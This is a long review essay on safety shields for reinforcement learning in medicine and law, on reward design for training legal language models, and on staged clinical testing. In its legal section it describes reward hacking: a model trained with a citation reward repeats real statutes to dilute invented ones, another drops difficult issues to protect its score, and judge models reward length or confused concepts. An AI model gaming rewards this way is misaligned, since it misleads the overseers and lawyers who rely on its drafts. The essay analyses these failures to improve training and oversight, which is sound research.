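Fixed rules could still do better than the predictive shield when the policy was poor. The shield only adjusts the policy's own preferences, so it helps little if all of them are bad.

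Kwon and colleagues prove that if the forecast overestimates glucose by no more than 10 mg/dL with a given probability, then any action the predictive shield permits keeps glucose at 70 mg/dL or above over the forecast period with at least that probability. The forecasts don't look accurate enough to meet this condition. On unseen data, the average error ranged from 8 to 30 mg/dL across the nine groups. It was above 10 in five of them, and highest in children with type 1 diabetes.

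The shield also doesn't enforce a hard constraint. It makes unsafe actions less likely by subtracting 5, 10 or 15 from the logarithm of their probability, then rescaling the probabilities. If the policy gives an unsafe dose a 90% chance and the only safe dose 10%, the unsafe dose still has about a 6% chance after a penalty of 5. The forecast check also switches off when glucose is between 60 and 80, because small errors in that range made the shield overreact, although a patient below 70 already has low blood sugar. The simulated improvement may well be real despite these gaps.

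### Shields during medical learning

The sepsis filter and both diabetes shields acted on policies that had already finished training, so their results don't measure harm during learning. There is little evidence about such harm in medicine.

*A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* describes a system that simulates 30 possible courses of the next half hour before it acts, and filters them by predicted glucose. The simulations begin only once the prediction error has dropped below 15 mg/dL, so the filter can't protect patients before then. In a doctoral thesis, Fiorino trained a neural network on safe sequences of expert decisions, used it to restrict exploration during online learning, and tested the method on a navigation task and a biomedical control problem. Nobody has to write the constraints down, but like limits inferred from doctors' records, such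 a filter may block a good action that the experts never happened to take.

A system can also learn the shield's model during use. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that estimates how likely each outcome is, assumes the worst case within its range of uncertainty, and recalculates the shield every 1,000 episodes by default. If each episode were a patient, 1,000 people would be treated before any of their outcomes were used to update the shield. A hospital could update it more often, but the shield for the earliest patients would still depend on the designer's initial assumptions.

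The shields best suited to live use are therefore those that need no model of the body, such as shields that check recorded allergies, dose caps, running totals and minimum gaps between doses. The only calculation the dosing shield needs is addition, so it can protect even the first patient.

### How shields fail

A shield can fail if its model is wrong. The dosing shield assumes that the patient receives what the doctor orders. If the pump delivers 20% too much, the shield still allows orders of 6, 2 and 2 units, and the patient gets 12 units instead of 10.

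A shield built exactly by the method of Alshiekh and colleagues permits every action once the environment does something that the model rules out. The shield has to work only in environments that fit the model, so the calculation counts the system as having won when the environment departs from it. A designer should therefore compare the model's predictions with events throughout treatment. If the pump's log shows 7.2 units after an order for 6, the system should stop and call a clinician.

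**An unmeasured state.** If an ambulance crew gave the patient 3 units and nobody recorded them, the shield would allow a total of 13. Jia, Burden and colleagues (2020) point out that some sepsis systems based their recommended vasopressor doses only on the patient's current condition. Without the previous dose, a system can't follow a rule against sudden changes, and its shield can't enforce one. The hospital knows the previous dose, so it can easily fix this by adding that dose to the state.

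When a fact is unknown, a shield can allow only the actions that are safe in every condition the patient might be in. If nobody has checked a patient's allergies, it would block penicillin until someone does. But if many facts are unknown, it may block every useful treatment. The review *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* describes a similar trade-off in surgery, where shields based on fixed safe sets can be too conservative.

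The dosing shield checks actions only against the rules it was given. It allows 2 units on day one and 6 on day two because nobody wrote a rule against tripling the dose overnight. Learning systems tend to find such gaps, as the taxi did when it waited for evening. Clinicians can look for missing rules by reviewing which of the allowed actions the system chooses, especially where it often picks the highest dose allowed. Adding a rule requires recalculating the shield.

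Suppose a doctor gives 7 units on day one, before the shield takes over, and no safe dose is left. Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call a state dangerous when every action carries too much risk, and their shield then allows only the least risky one. That doesn't help here, because every dose is certain to lead to a violation. Someone has to decide whether the patient should get 1 unit too few or 1 too many, and a calculation that counts only whether a violation occurs can't settle that. Once a violation has happened, their shield permits no actions. That is acceptable in a simulation that ends there, but the patient still needs her dose on day three.

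A drone in trouble can land, but medicine seldom has an equivalent, so the usual fallback is to call a clinician. The shield has to allow for the time the clinician takes to arrive. In the earlier lactate example, the level had to stay below 8.5 mmol/L and could rise by 0.5 an hour. If a clinician may take two hours to arrive, the system has to call before lactate reaches 7.5.

The number of calls matters too. Zhang and Mi's filter changed 21% of decisions. With a decision every four hours, as in most sepsis studies, a doctor who had to approve each change would get more than one call per patient per day. The doctor would also need to know why the shield intervened. Rieder and colleagues generate small decision trees that show how risky the situation is, which actions the shield allows, and what a blocked action could lead to. For the proposed 7 units, the explanation could be as short as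 "7 + 2 + 2 is more than 10".

### Legal rules that suit a shield

A shield can enforce a legal rule if every violation shows up in a finite record of events. Deadlines, required steps, notice periods and approval by a second person all meet this test. In the benefits office, a shield would remove "suspend" from the options until fourteen days had passed since the notice and someone had considered any reply. If the notice rule is the only rule, the office can keep paying in the meantime, so a safe action always remains.

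No record can prove that an office violated a duty to decide "eventually", because however long it has waited, it might still decide tomorrow. A duty to decide "within a reasonable time" has a similar problem until an official sets a date.

Shields are most useful for deadlines that require preparation. The authority that closes a building in an emergency must give the owner a hearing within seven days. If it has to book a room two days ahead, the shield would require a booking by day five. If the legislature shortened the deadline to five days, a recalculated shield would require a booking by day three for new closures.

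A shield that looks ahead can also produce a bad result. Suppose the authority can hold three hearings a day, and 21 owners are already due a hearing in the next seven days. Another emergency closure would make a missed deadline certain, so an absolute shield would block it and leave people inside a building that might collapse. This would follow the rules as written, but few lawyers would accept that a hearing deadline outweighs an immediate danger to life. The designer could rank the two duties in advance, but it would be safer for the shield to pass the case to an official, who can close the building and find another room for the hearing.

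## Training language models to reason about law

The official who takes over a case from a shield still has to write a decision, and a language model can draft it. A shield can check that a draft exists and that somebody has approved it, but it cannot check the legal argument against a list of safe sentences, because nobody can write that list in advance. Developers therefore try to improve the drafts through training. Drafts written during training have no legal force, so a bad one does not lose a claimant any money. The danger is that the model, once in use, repeats whatever behavior was rewarded in training, including behavior nobody intended.

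### How the training works

A language model writes text piece by piece, choosing each piece according to probabilities that training can change. A common method for changing them is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The model writes several answers to the same question, and a scoring procedure gives each one a reward. Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unilaw-R1*, set out how each answer is then compared with its group:

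A_i = (r_i − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Here r_i is the reward for answer i, and A_i is its advantage. If one of four answers is right and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. To prevent sudden jumps, it maximises the group average of:

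min(ρ_i × A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A_i) − β × D

The ratio ρ_i is the new model's probability of writing answer i divided by the old model's. When ε is 0.2, raising the probability of a good answer by more than 20% brings no further gain. D measures how far the model has moved from a reference version, and β sets the size of the penalty for moving.

If all the answers to a question earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. An invented statute only lowers the reward, as any penalty does, so a better conclusion can make up for it.

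Everything therefore depends on the reward. Developers tried four main kinds in 2025 and 2026.

| Reward | How a developer calculates it | What can earn it without sound reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outcome | Compare the answer with an exam key or a court's order | A lucky guess |
| Valid citation | Look up each cited statute in a database | Real statutes that are irrelevant or repeated |
| Another model's judgement | Ask a second model to score the reasoning | Text that the second model mistakes for good law |
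| Coverage of issues | Compare the answer with the issues a court dealt with | Naming an issue without analysing it |

### Exam questions in China

Cai and colleagues combined an outcome reward with another model's judgement. They started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general model with 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training changes. First they trained it to imitate about 17,000 worked solutions to multiple-choice questions on Chinese law, most of them written by a larger model, DeepSeek-R1. Then they used GRPO on 8,000 questions with this reward:

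reward = 0.9 × accuracy + 0.1 × format + 0.1 × legal validity

Accuracy and format are each scored 0 or 1. For legal validity, another model scores the reasoning 0, 1 or 2, depending on how well the reasoning agrees with the expected answer and follows rules of legal argument and citation.

The judging model's score for reasoning has a small weight, but its influence on training grows as the model being trained gets better at the exam. A right answer in the right format earns 1.0 even if the reasoning is worthless, while a wrong answer with perfect marks for reasoning and format earns 0.3. But GRPO rescales rewards within each group. Suppose all four answers are right and the judging model gives one of them a higher score for reasoning, so the rewards are 1.2, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.0. The advantages are then 1.73 and −0.58, the same as when only one answer was right.

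The original model averaged 46.6% across three Chinese legal benchmarks, and the version trained on worked solutions averaged 48.0%. A version labelled "RL" averaged 50.4%, and the full Unilaw-R1 averaged 53.2%. Cai and colleagues do not clearly explain how the last two differ. If the "RL" version skipped the worked solutions and the full model had both kinds of training, reinforcement learning added 5.2 points to what worked solutions achieved alone. If the "RL" version had both, reinforcement learning added only 2.4 points, and the other 2.8 came from having the model review and revise its answers. The first reading fits better, because the full model's 39.5% on the team's own 800-question exam matches the score they report for a single unrevised answer.

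All the training had raised that exam score from 29.9% to 39.5%. One round of review and revision then raised it to 50.5%, a larger gain of 11 points. An office with a limited budget might therefore do better to have a model check its drafts than to train it further.

Adding the legal-validity reward made training faster and improved accuracy. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not evaluate the reasoning step by step, so the results don't show whether the model argued better or only chose the right option more often.

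### Scoring the issues in Korean judgments

A court judgment records the outcome, the issues the court considered and what it concluded on each. Lee, On and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics*, used this information to build LEGIT, a set of 24,406 Korean civil and administrative judgments. They left out cases likely to depend on a judge's discretion, such as claims for pain and suffering.

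For each judgment, a language model extracted the facts and arranged the issues as a tree. In one case, beneficiaries sue an insurance company after a death. The top issue is whether the company must pay. That depends on whether the policy covers the death, which depends on whether the death was sudden, fortuitous and caused by something external.

An answer earns 5 points for predicting the court's order. Mentioning the issues below the top one is worth up to 2 points in total, and reaching the court's conclusions on them is worth up to 3. If there are six such issues and an answer predicts the order, mentions four issues and gets three of those right, it scores:

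5 + 4 × 2/6 + 3 × 3/6 = 7.83

Lee and colleagues used GRPO with this score to train Gemma-3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model. A larger model from the same family judged the answers during training. Gemini-2.0-Flash judged the final test of 300 cases, so that tricks that worked only on the training judge would not raise the final score. The average score rose from 4.02 to 4.77, close to the 4.82 of a 27-billion-parameter model without this training.

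A version rewarded only for predicting the correct order reached 4.31, and it predicted even fewer orders correctly than the version trained on the full score. This is good evidence that rewarding the reasoning can also improve the outcome. However, the team ran each kind of training only once, so chance may explain part of the difference.

The trained model got more orders and conclusions right, but it mentioned fewer issues. Lee and colleagues suggest that it learned to avoid difficult issues because a wrong conclusion on one can lead to a wrong conclusion on the issue above it. The scoring weights make this plausible. In a case with seven issues below the top one, mentioning an issue earns 2/7 of a point, or about 0.29, while the correct order earns 5. If the model would get the issue wrong, mentioning it raises the expected score only if doing so lowers the chance of predicting the right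 order by less than 5.7 percentage points.

This is a serious defect for an authority with a duty to give reasons, because the argument a draft leaves out may be the one the losing party most wanted answered. A designer could increase the points for coverage, but the model might then name issues without analysing them. Searching for relevant statutes and precedents and adding them to the question raised the score by about 0.4 and also improved coverage. Lee and colleagues suggest combining the two methods.

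Two groups of licensed lawyers scored the same answers as the GPT and Gemini models used as judges. Agreement between the two groups of lawyers was 0.87, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement between the lawyers and the models was between 0.62 and 0.74. Gemini-2.0-Flash was more lenient than the lawyers and sometimes accepted a similar but legally different concept. If the judge used in training makes the same mistake, the model being trained earns reward for confusing the two concepts.

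The facts in LEGIT come from judgments, which were written after a court had heard the evidence and decided what happened. A benefits office has to work from a file in which the facts are still disputed, so a model that does well on LEGIT may do worse there.

### Repeating real statutes to hide false ones

Invented citations are a well-known fault of language models, and a citation is easier to check than an argument. Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs*, tested what happens when a model earns reward for citing real statutes. They used Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, and first trained it to imitate reasoning on 2.7 million examples from Chinese court documents. They then applied reinforcement learning with rewards for the legal tasks themselves and this additional one:

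citation reward = authentic citations / all citations

A program extracts the name, article number and wording of each statute that the model cites in its reasoning. It finds the closest real provision and counts the citation as authentic only if the name and number match and the wording appears in the official text. An answer with no citations scores zero.

The check on each citation is strict, but the formula counts every repetition. An answer with two real citations and two invented ones scores 0.5. If the model repeats each real citation until it appears five times, ten of the twelve citations are real and the score rises to 0.83, even though both invented citations remain.

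Hu and colleagues compared three versions of the model, all built on the same imitation training, on the same cases. One had no reinforcement learning, one used ordinary GRPO with the citation reward always on, and one used a schedule that could switch that reward off. The "Law" score measures how well the statutes a model applies match those in the actual judgment.

| Version | Law score | Citation reward | Citations per answer | Mentions of each correct, relevant statute |
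|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 0.667 | 0.542 | 3.18 | 1.21 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 0.669 | 0.934 | 12.46 | 4.87 |
| Scheduled reward | 0.681 | 0.761 | 4.27 | 1.48 |

Under ordinary GRPO, the citation reward rose by 0.392 while the Law score rose by only 0.002. This suggested that the model had found a way to earn the reward without applying the law better. It did so by citing the correct, relevant statutes about four times as often as before, which reduced the share of false citations. This is reward hacking, even though the program that checked the citations worked as designed.

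Repetition may not explain the whole increase. If the averages describe a typical answer, about 1.5 of the original 3.2 citations were false. Adding only real citations to reach 12.5 would raise the reward to about 0.88, so the rise to 0.93 suggests that the number of false citations also fell somewhat. But a lawyer would now have to check twelve citations to find the false one, and many readers would take the long list as a sign of careful work.

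The schedule, called LABPO, makes the citation reward temporary. Every 100 training steps, it tests the model on separate cases. If the best score has risen by less than 0.0005 over the last four tests, it switches the reward off and restores the best earlier version of the model. Training then continues with the next temporary reward, or with only the main rewards if none is left. The full system has six temporary rewards, including ones for answer format, formal style and whether the cited statutes support the conclusion.

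Scheduling removed most of the repetition, but the model still gave more citations than before reinforcement learning. By the same rough calculation, each answer contained about one false citation, slightly more than under ordinary GRPO. The Law score was the highest of the three, but the differences were small and Hu and colleagues give no margin of error for them.

The schedule responds when the test score stops rising and doesn't detect reward hacking directly, so it would keep the citation reward if repeated citations also raised that score. This could happen if the test includes a judging model that gives higher scores to long lists of statutes, as if they showed thoroughness. Restoring earlier versions also repeats work, which can increase the number of training steps by up to 80%.

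Counting each statute only once would remove the reward for repetition, but the model could still cite real statutes that are irrelevant to the case. It would be more reliable to run the checking program on every finished draft and return any that contain a false citation. Like a shield, the check would work regardless of what the model had learned. A person would still have to decide whether the statutes were relevant.

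Reinforcement learning also added little to the average score. On ChJGBench, a benchmark of 3,462 Chinese cases, imitation training raised it from 0.641 to 0.767. Ordinary GRPO with all the rewards left it at 0.767, and the schedule raised it to 0.779.

### Formally verified law as the reward

Heydari and Leowald (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, propose taking the reward from a proof checker instead of a judging model. A language model would translate statutes into programs, using an extended version of Catala, a programming language designed for law. Catala lets a programmer write a general rule together with its exceptions, and reports a conflict if two exceptions apply at once. The reward would have three tiers:

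- Full marks if the program passes a type check and a set of tests.
- Partial credit if it passes the type check but fails to meet the conditions that the program is supposed to satisfy.
- Zero if it fails the type check.

A type check catches basic confusions, such as adding a date to a sum of money. The tests come from legal commentaries and worked examples. For each condition, the checker uses a solver to search for an input that would break it. If the solver proves that no such input exists, the condition holds in every case, which is a much stronger guarantee than testing a few thousand examples.

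German deadlines are an example of what such a proof covers. Suppose an event on 31 January 2026 starts a period of one month. February has no 31st day, so the period ends on 28 February. Because that is a Saturday, the deadline moves to Monday, 2 March. Heydari and Leowald would have the checker prove that a deadline never falls before the event that started the period, and that the weekend rule never moves the deadline earlier.

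A program that left out the weekend rule would give 28 February and still satisfy both conditions. Only a test with a deadline on a weekend or holiday would expose the mistake. Without such a test, the wrong program gets a full score, and training makes similar programs more likely.

The checker certifies that a program meets the stated conditions, not that it matches the statute. Heydari and Leowald therefore claim too much when they call the reward "non-gameable in the relevant sense" on the grounds that the checker never rewards anything it can't certify. They acknowledge this gap and propose narrowing it by translating each program back into ordinary language and comparing the result with the original text. But if another language model makes that comparison, the reward again depends on a model's judgement.

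The proof also doesn't show that the facts entered into the program are correct. If the law counts a deadline from the day a letter is delivered, and a clerk enters the day it was posted, a verified program will still calculate the wrong deadline.

Vague terms limit the proof further. For a question about the US Congress's power to regulate commerce, Heydari and Leowald have the language model mark each of five factors as supporting the regulation, opposing it or neutral, and give a written reason. The checker confirms that the model has dealt with every factor in the right order, but it can't determine whether an activity is "economic in nature". A model that marked all five factors neutral would still pass the completeness check. A reward based on that check could therefore teach a model to fill in the form without analysing the case.

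They reply that precedent gradually settles what vague terms mean. For example, since the Supreme Court's decision in *Raich*, growing marijuana for personal medical use counts as economic activity. The point is fair, but precedents can also be overturned. One of their footnotes describes an appeals court that relied on an earlier case to hold that a dredge was not a vessel, a decision the Supreme Court reversed. A program that encoded the appeals court's answer could have passed every check and still been wrong.

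Nobody has yet shown that the full proposal works. Heydari and Leowald rely partly on results from mathematics, where language models trained with proof checkers have reached medal level in competitions. They also cite a test in which GPT-4.1 translated French tax law into Catala. In that test, 88.8% of the programs had valid syntax, though a program with valid syntax can still misstate the law.

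The proposal is most promising for deadlines, taxes and eligibility rules. Writing French family benefits law in Catala has already helped reveal an error in the official software. But once lawyers have checked such a program, a benefits office can run it directly and use a language model only to explain the result.

### How well models judge legal answers

Much legal reasoning has neither an answer key nor a proof, so many rewards will still depend on a judging model. *LEGALREWARDBENCH* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests how reliable these models are. It has 1,331 pairs of answers, mainly on Chinese law. Annotators confirmed which answer in each pair was better, and a judging model has to pick the same one, which it would do 50% of the time by guessing.

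Claude Opus 4.7 picked the better answer in 86.9% of pairs and GPT-5.5 in 83.7%. LegalOne-8B, a model built for law, scored 74.7% overall and only 54.8% on legal drafting, barely better than guessing. Accuracy also varied by task for GPT-5.5, which scored 93.0% on legal knowledge but 73.0% on tasks such as predicting sentences and outcomes.

When annotators independently rechecked 5% of the pairs, they agreed about 80% of the time, so the best models may be close to the limit of what this benchmark can measure. The pairs are also easier than many that arise in training, where GRPO often has to rank several similar answers from the same model. For the benchmark, the team chose answers with a clear gap in quality and removed pairs where an annotator disagreed with the automatic score.

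A judge's consistent errors matter more than its random ones, which slow training but partly cancel out. If a judge regularly prefers longer answers, the model learns to write longer answers. The better answers in this benchmark were on average a third longer than the worse ones, so a judge with that bias could still score well.

Giving the judge a reference answer helped most. Claude Opus 4.7 rose to 91.8%, and Qwen3-14B, a much smaller model, went from 77.8% to 86.1%. Training a specialized legal judge helped less. Qwen3-8B scored 75.7% without training and 79.0% after GRPO training on 39,000 pairs, while another training method lowered its score to 73.0%. With a reference answer and no training, Qwen3-8B reached 82.3%. Huang and colleagues therefore recommend using a strong general model and giving it reference answers where they exist, though a new dispute has none.

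They also checked whether a better judge leads to better answers. A small model wrote four answers to each question, and a judge chose one. The average score on two other legal benchmarks was 51.0% with a single answer, 54.3% when Claude Opus 4.5 chose, and 50.9% when the weakest judge chose.

### Small legal models and large general ones

Hu and colleagues' trained model scored 0.779 on ChJGBench, ahead of the much larger general models Gemini 3 Pro Preview (0.747), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.729), Grok 4 (0.717) and GPT-5.1 (0.680). It also did best at identifying the statutes that apply. The comparison favours their model somewhat, because it was trained on millions of Chinese court documents and several of the researchers had also created the benchmark.

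Its advantage did not extend to questions about judicial ethics in New York, where it answered 68.8% correctly and GPT-5.1 answered 83.6%. The general models in this comparison date from 2025, and newer ones may have closed the gap on Chinese law. Huang and colleagues tested two newer models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, on judging legal answers, but a model that judges answers well may not write them well.

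## Testing and learning with real patients

A judging model can score a legal draft before anyone relies on it, but no score calculated beforehand can show what a treatment policy will do to patients. Old records, simulators and off-policy evaluation depend on assumptions that only real treatment can test. Hospitals therefore need to introduce a new system in stages, with somebody at each stage who can stop it. Of the systems tested on people so far, most that chose drug doses used a fixed policy, while those that kept learning sent messages or adjusted exercises.

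### From old records to live decisions

Zhao arranges the evidence for a policy as a ladder with six rungs. A team first justifies its choice of states, actions and reward, then checks that the records can support the comparison it wants to make. Next, it estimates the policy's value and tests that estimate under changed conditions. The last two rungs are a prospective study and continued monitoring after launch. Zhao wants every study to name the highest rung it reached, so that nobody mistakes a simulation for clinical validation.

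Within the upper rungs, a hospital can increase patients' exposure step by step. For a system that recommends drug doses, the steps might look like this:

| Stage | What the team measures | What stops progress | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay and simulation | Recommendations for past patients, outcomes for simulated ones | A broken hard constraint, or a missed threshold set in advance | Lead clinical investigator |
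| Silent running | Recommendations for current patients that their doctors don't see | A forbidden dose, late or missing data, disagreement nobody can explain | Head of the ward |
| Advice doctors may reject | Rejections, reasons, response times, harm | Serious harm, or doctors approving doses unread | Treating doctor for each dose, ethics board for the study |
| Controlled trial | Patients' outcomes compared with usual care | Harm above a limit set in advance | Independent monitoring board |
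| Learning in use | All of these, after every update | Worse outcomes, or patients unlike those in the trial | Hospital committee that can restore the old version |

Silent running can reveal faults that don't show up in old records, such as a laboratory result that arrives two hours after the decision it should have informed. It can't show whether the system's choices would have helped, because patients receive the treatment their doctors choose. It also tests the system only in the conditions patients reach under that treatment. Zhao points out that a new policy changes which conditions patients reach, so a system that performs well in silent running may face unfamiliar conditions once doctors follow its choices.

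When doctors can see the system's advice, the treatment depends on both the system and the doctor. A doctor who catches every bad dose makes the system look safer than it is, while one who gets too many alerts may approve doses without reading them. If a study records only patients' outcomes, researchers can't tell which of these happened.

### Fifteen volunteers under propofol

In *Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Propofol Anesthesia*, Moore, Pyeatt and colleagues (2014) tested a system in simulation and then in an operating room at Stanford. The system adjusted the dose of propofol, a short-acting drug that makes patients unconscious, to keep the bispectral index at a chosen target. This index is calculated from the brain's electrical activity and ranges from 0, when there is none, to 100 in a fully awake person. Every five seconds the system chose one of 15 infusion rates, and it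 received a higher reward the closer the index was to the target.

The system learned by Q-learning on a simulated 21-year-old man, in 50 million episodes of 5,000 seconds each, or about 7,900 years of simulated anaesthesia. With ε at 1%, roughly 500 million of its dose choices were random. The researchers then tested the finished policy on 1,000 varied simulated patients. One of their goals was to keep the index within 5 points of the target at least 80% of the time, and the simulated median was 82.4%. The lead clinical investigator reviewed the results before approving human tests, and the university's ethics board approved the protocol.

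In early pilot tests on volunteers, the index sometimes swung back and forth because filtering the noisy signal added a delay on top of the time the drug took to work. The team changed how the system read the signal before the main study.

Fifteen healthy volunteers aged 18 to 26 took part in that study. An anaesthetist started the system, and staff monitored vital signs to the usual professional standard. The system held each volunteer at an index of 40 and at 60, in random order. At each level, the team applied an electrical stimulus to the thigh to imitate surgery.

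Moore and colleagues report that the index was within 5 points of the target for a median of 85.5% of the time. That figure doesn't match their 15 results for individual volunteers, which have a median of 76.1%. Only four volunteers reached the goal of 80%. Control was worse at the deeper level, where the individual results had a median of 67.2%, although the summary gives 79.0%. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

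When the team raised the target from 40 to 60, the system correctly stopped the drug and waited for the index to rise. In five of eight volunteers it stayed low, apparently because they had fallen into ordinary sleep, which no simulated patient had done. A clinician woke one of them after ten minutes by speaking and shaking a shoulder. The low readings were harmless because the system was giving no drug, but they showed that the index alone can't distinguish sleep from anaesthesia.

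The policy was fixed throughout. Moore and colleagues thought online learning was workable but preferred a fixed policy when they sought ethics approval, because it is easier to argue that a system is safe if its behaviour doesn't change. They also warn that their system can't reliably handle a long loss of the brain signal and would need to be part of a larger system. Later work has not clearly gone further. *A Systematic Literature Review of Precision Anesthesia Through Machine Learning* lists three reinforcement learning controllers from 2023 and 2025, all tested in simulation.

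### Sixteen patients on insulin

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), a different team from the one behind the lactate study, followed the stages more closely in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*. Their system learned from the records of 12,981 hospital patients. It trained inside a model of how patients' glucose responds to insulin, and a second training signal kept its doses close to what doctors had ordered.

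In the first comparison with doctors, the system and 15 physicians recommended 226 doses for 40 past patients, and a panel of three specialists set reference doses. The system's average error was 1.18 units, compared with 1.46 for junior physicians, 1.27 for intermediate ones and 0.95 for senior ones. In another test, using cases from a different hospital, specialists preferred the system's plan to the treating doctor's about 65% of the time, without knowing which was which. These tests measure agreement with experts, so a dose better than the panel's would count as an error in the first test.

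The hospital then connected the system to its live records, and doctors reviewed 40 plans at the bedside. When they repeated the review after at least two weeks of working with the system, they adopted 77.5% of the plans, more than before. Wang and colleagues interpret the increase as growing trust. It could also mean the doctors were checking less carefully, and we can't tell which from the adoption rate alone.

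In the final trial, the system recommended insulin doses for 16 patients for up to five days each. The trial excluded pregnant women, patients awaiting surgery and those with dangerous complications of diabetes. A doctor had to confirm the doses twice a day and could reject any of them. Doctors accepted 90.2% of the doses. The team describes only version 1.0 of the system and mentions no updates during the trial, so the policy appears to have been fixed.

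Average blood glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L between the first and last day. The share of time in the target range rose from 61.4% to 85.5%, while time below the range barely changed, from 1.2% to 1.3%. No patient had severe low blood sugar.

But every patient used the system, so the trial can't separate its effect from the effect of being in a specialist ward with standard meals and frequent glucose tests. When planning the trial, the researchers seem to have expected clinicians' ordinary adjustments to lower average glucose by 2.5 mmol/L, from about 11. With the system, it fell by the same amount. The results show that doctors could use the system in a ward without low blood sugar becoming obviously more common, but they don't show that it improved on usual care.

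*Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (Ying, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports a controlled trial that compared an AI-based insulin system with senior physicians in several hospitals. According to the summary by epocrates, a medical reference service, patients spent 76.4% of the time in the target glucose range with the system and 73.6% with the physicians. The 95% interval for the difference ran from 2.7 percentage points worse to 8.0 points better. This met the trial's standard, which was that the system be no more than 6 points worse, but the system may be no better than the physicians. Adverse events didn't differ significantly. AJMC (2025), a managed-care journal, notes that all the hospitals were in China and that the trial was short.

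This is much stronger evidence than a comparison of the first day with the last. But a hospital would need to find out how the developers trained the system, and whether they updated it during the trial, before counting this as evidence for reinforcement learning.

### Randomising every message

In an ordinary trial, researchers randomise each person once. In a micro-randomised trial, an app randomises the same person at every decision point, perhaps several times a day, to receive a prompt or not, and measures what happens soon afterwards. One person can then provide hundreds of comparisons between moments with and without a prompt. Zhao credits the research on HeartSteps, an app that encourages physical activity, with helping to establish this design and its learning algorithms.

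The design doesn't require learning, because researchers can fix the chance of a prompt for the whole study. In a learning version, the algorithm raises that chance in situations where prompts seem to work and lowers it elsewhere. Oralytics, the toothbrushing app described earlier, did this throughout its trial, updating every Sunday.

Designers usually set a floor and a ceiling for the probability, such as 20% and 80%. These limits stop the algorithm from settling too early on a wrong estimate, and they protect the final analysis from very large weights. When researchers correct for the unequal probabilities, they give a moment when the app sent a prompt that had only a 2% chance a weight of 1/0.02, or 50. With a floor of 20%, no prompt can have a weight above 5. Zhao wants studies to report these probabilities, the conditions under which the app may send nothing, and any limits on the burden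 for participants.

Staff have to monitor the software as well as the participants. They need to know each day whether the data arrived, whether the last update ran, and whether the app is sending prompts as often as its recorded probabilities imply. If it records a 50% probability for each of 1,000 decisions but sends 560 prompts, something is probably wrong, since random variation alone rarely moves the total more than about 32 from the expected 500.

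Oralytics could fall back on sending prompts at random because sending or not sending one was acceptable at any time. Propofol dosing has no such safe default. If the brain signal fails during surgery, stopping the drug may let the patient wake, and continuing it may depress breathing. More generally, Zhao argues that a low-risk message can support cautious online learning, while a drug may need evidence beforehand and close supervision. Messages also give quick feedback and their effects usually fade, so a bad Sunday update does limited damage before the next one, whereas an overdose may kill the patient before the system can correct it.

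*Machine learning-based adaptive personalization in virtual reality stroke rehabilitation*, a 2026 review, includes eight studies in which algorithms based on reinforcement learning adjusted the difficulty of exercises in real time. In one, Q-learning moved the targets a patient had to reach, using a reward the therapist had defined. A badly chosen target wastes an attempt, and the therapist can change the reward. Exercise assistants have also been tested in large randomised trials, such as the one Lee, Hegde and colleagues report in *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

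Safe learning doesn't guarantee a useful result. *Personalizing a mental health texting intervention using reinforcement learning* describes a three-group trial of StayWell, a text-message programme. A learning algorithm chose the timing and type of tips for one group, the second received tips at random, and the third received only messages asking about mood. Across the groups, depression scores fell by 25% on average and anxiety scores by 24%, but the algorithm did not improve outcomes overall. Without the other groups, a reader could easily have credited the algorithm with the whole 25% fall, and the 16-patient insulin trial is open to the same kind of misreading.

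People with mild depression did better with the algorithm, but this result came only from an unplanned analysis, so a new trial needs to test it. The group that received no tips answered the most mood messages, which suggests that extra messages can make people respond less, even when each one is harmless.

Short-term responses can also mislead. The review *AI Applications for Chronic Condition Self-Management* describes a five-week pilot in which an algorithm kept adapting its activity suggestions for ten people with chronic back pain. They reported walking 4.9 minutes more a day, but their pain was no different. An algorithm rewarded when patients walk more will keep getting better at suggesting walking, whether or not it helps with their pain.

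### Three thousand cases without a violation

The insulin trial had no severe low blood sugar, but 16 patients are too few to show that it is rare. If each patient has a probability p of severe harm, the chance of seeing none in n patients is:

P(no harm in n patients) = (1 − p)ⁿ

If the true rate of severe harm were 17%, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing no severe harm in 16 patients. Seeing none is therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with severe harm to one patient in six.

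To claim a rate below one in 1,000 with the same confidence, the team needs enough harmless cases that such a run would happen at most 5% of the time if the rate were one in 1,000:

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

Statisticians often simplify this to the rule of three, in which the 95% upper limit on the rate of harm is about 3/n after n cases with no harm. The insulin trial enrolled 16 patients in about 100 days. At that pace, enrolling 2,995 patients would take about 51 years.

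Silent running is faster if the only goal is to measure how often the system proposes a forbidden dose. A ward with 20 patients and a decision every four hours produces 120 recommendations a day, or 3,000 in 25 days. But the calculation requires independent cases, and if each patient stays five days, those 3,000 recommendations concern only 100 people. If the system fails for patients whose allergies nobody recorded, 30 decisions about one patient test that weakness only once. Finding no violations in 100 patients then leaves an upper limit of about 3% on the share of patients affected.

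The team also has to notice violations. If its checks catch only half of them, it needs about 6,000 cases to make the same claim.

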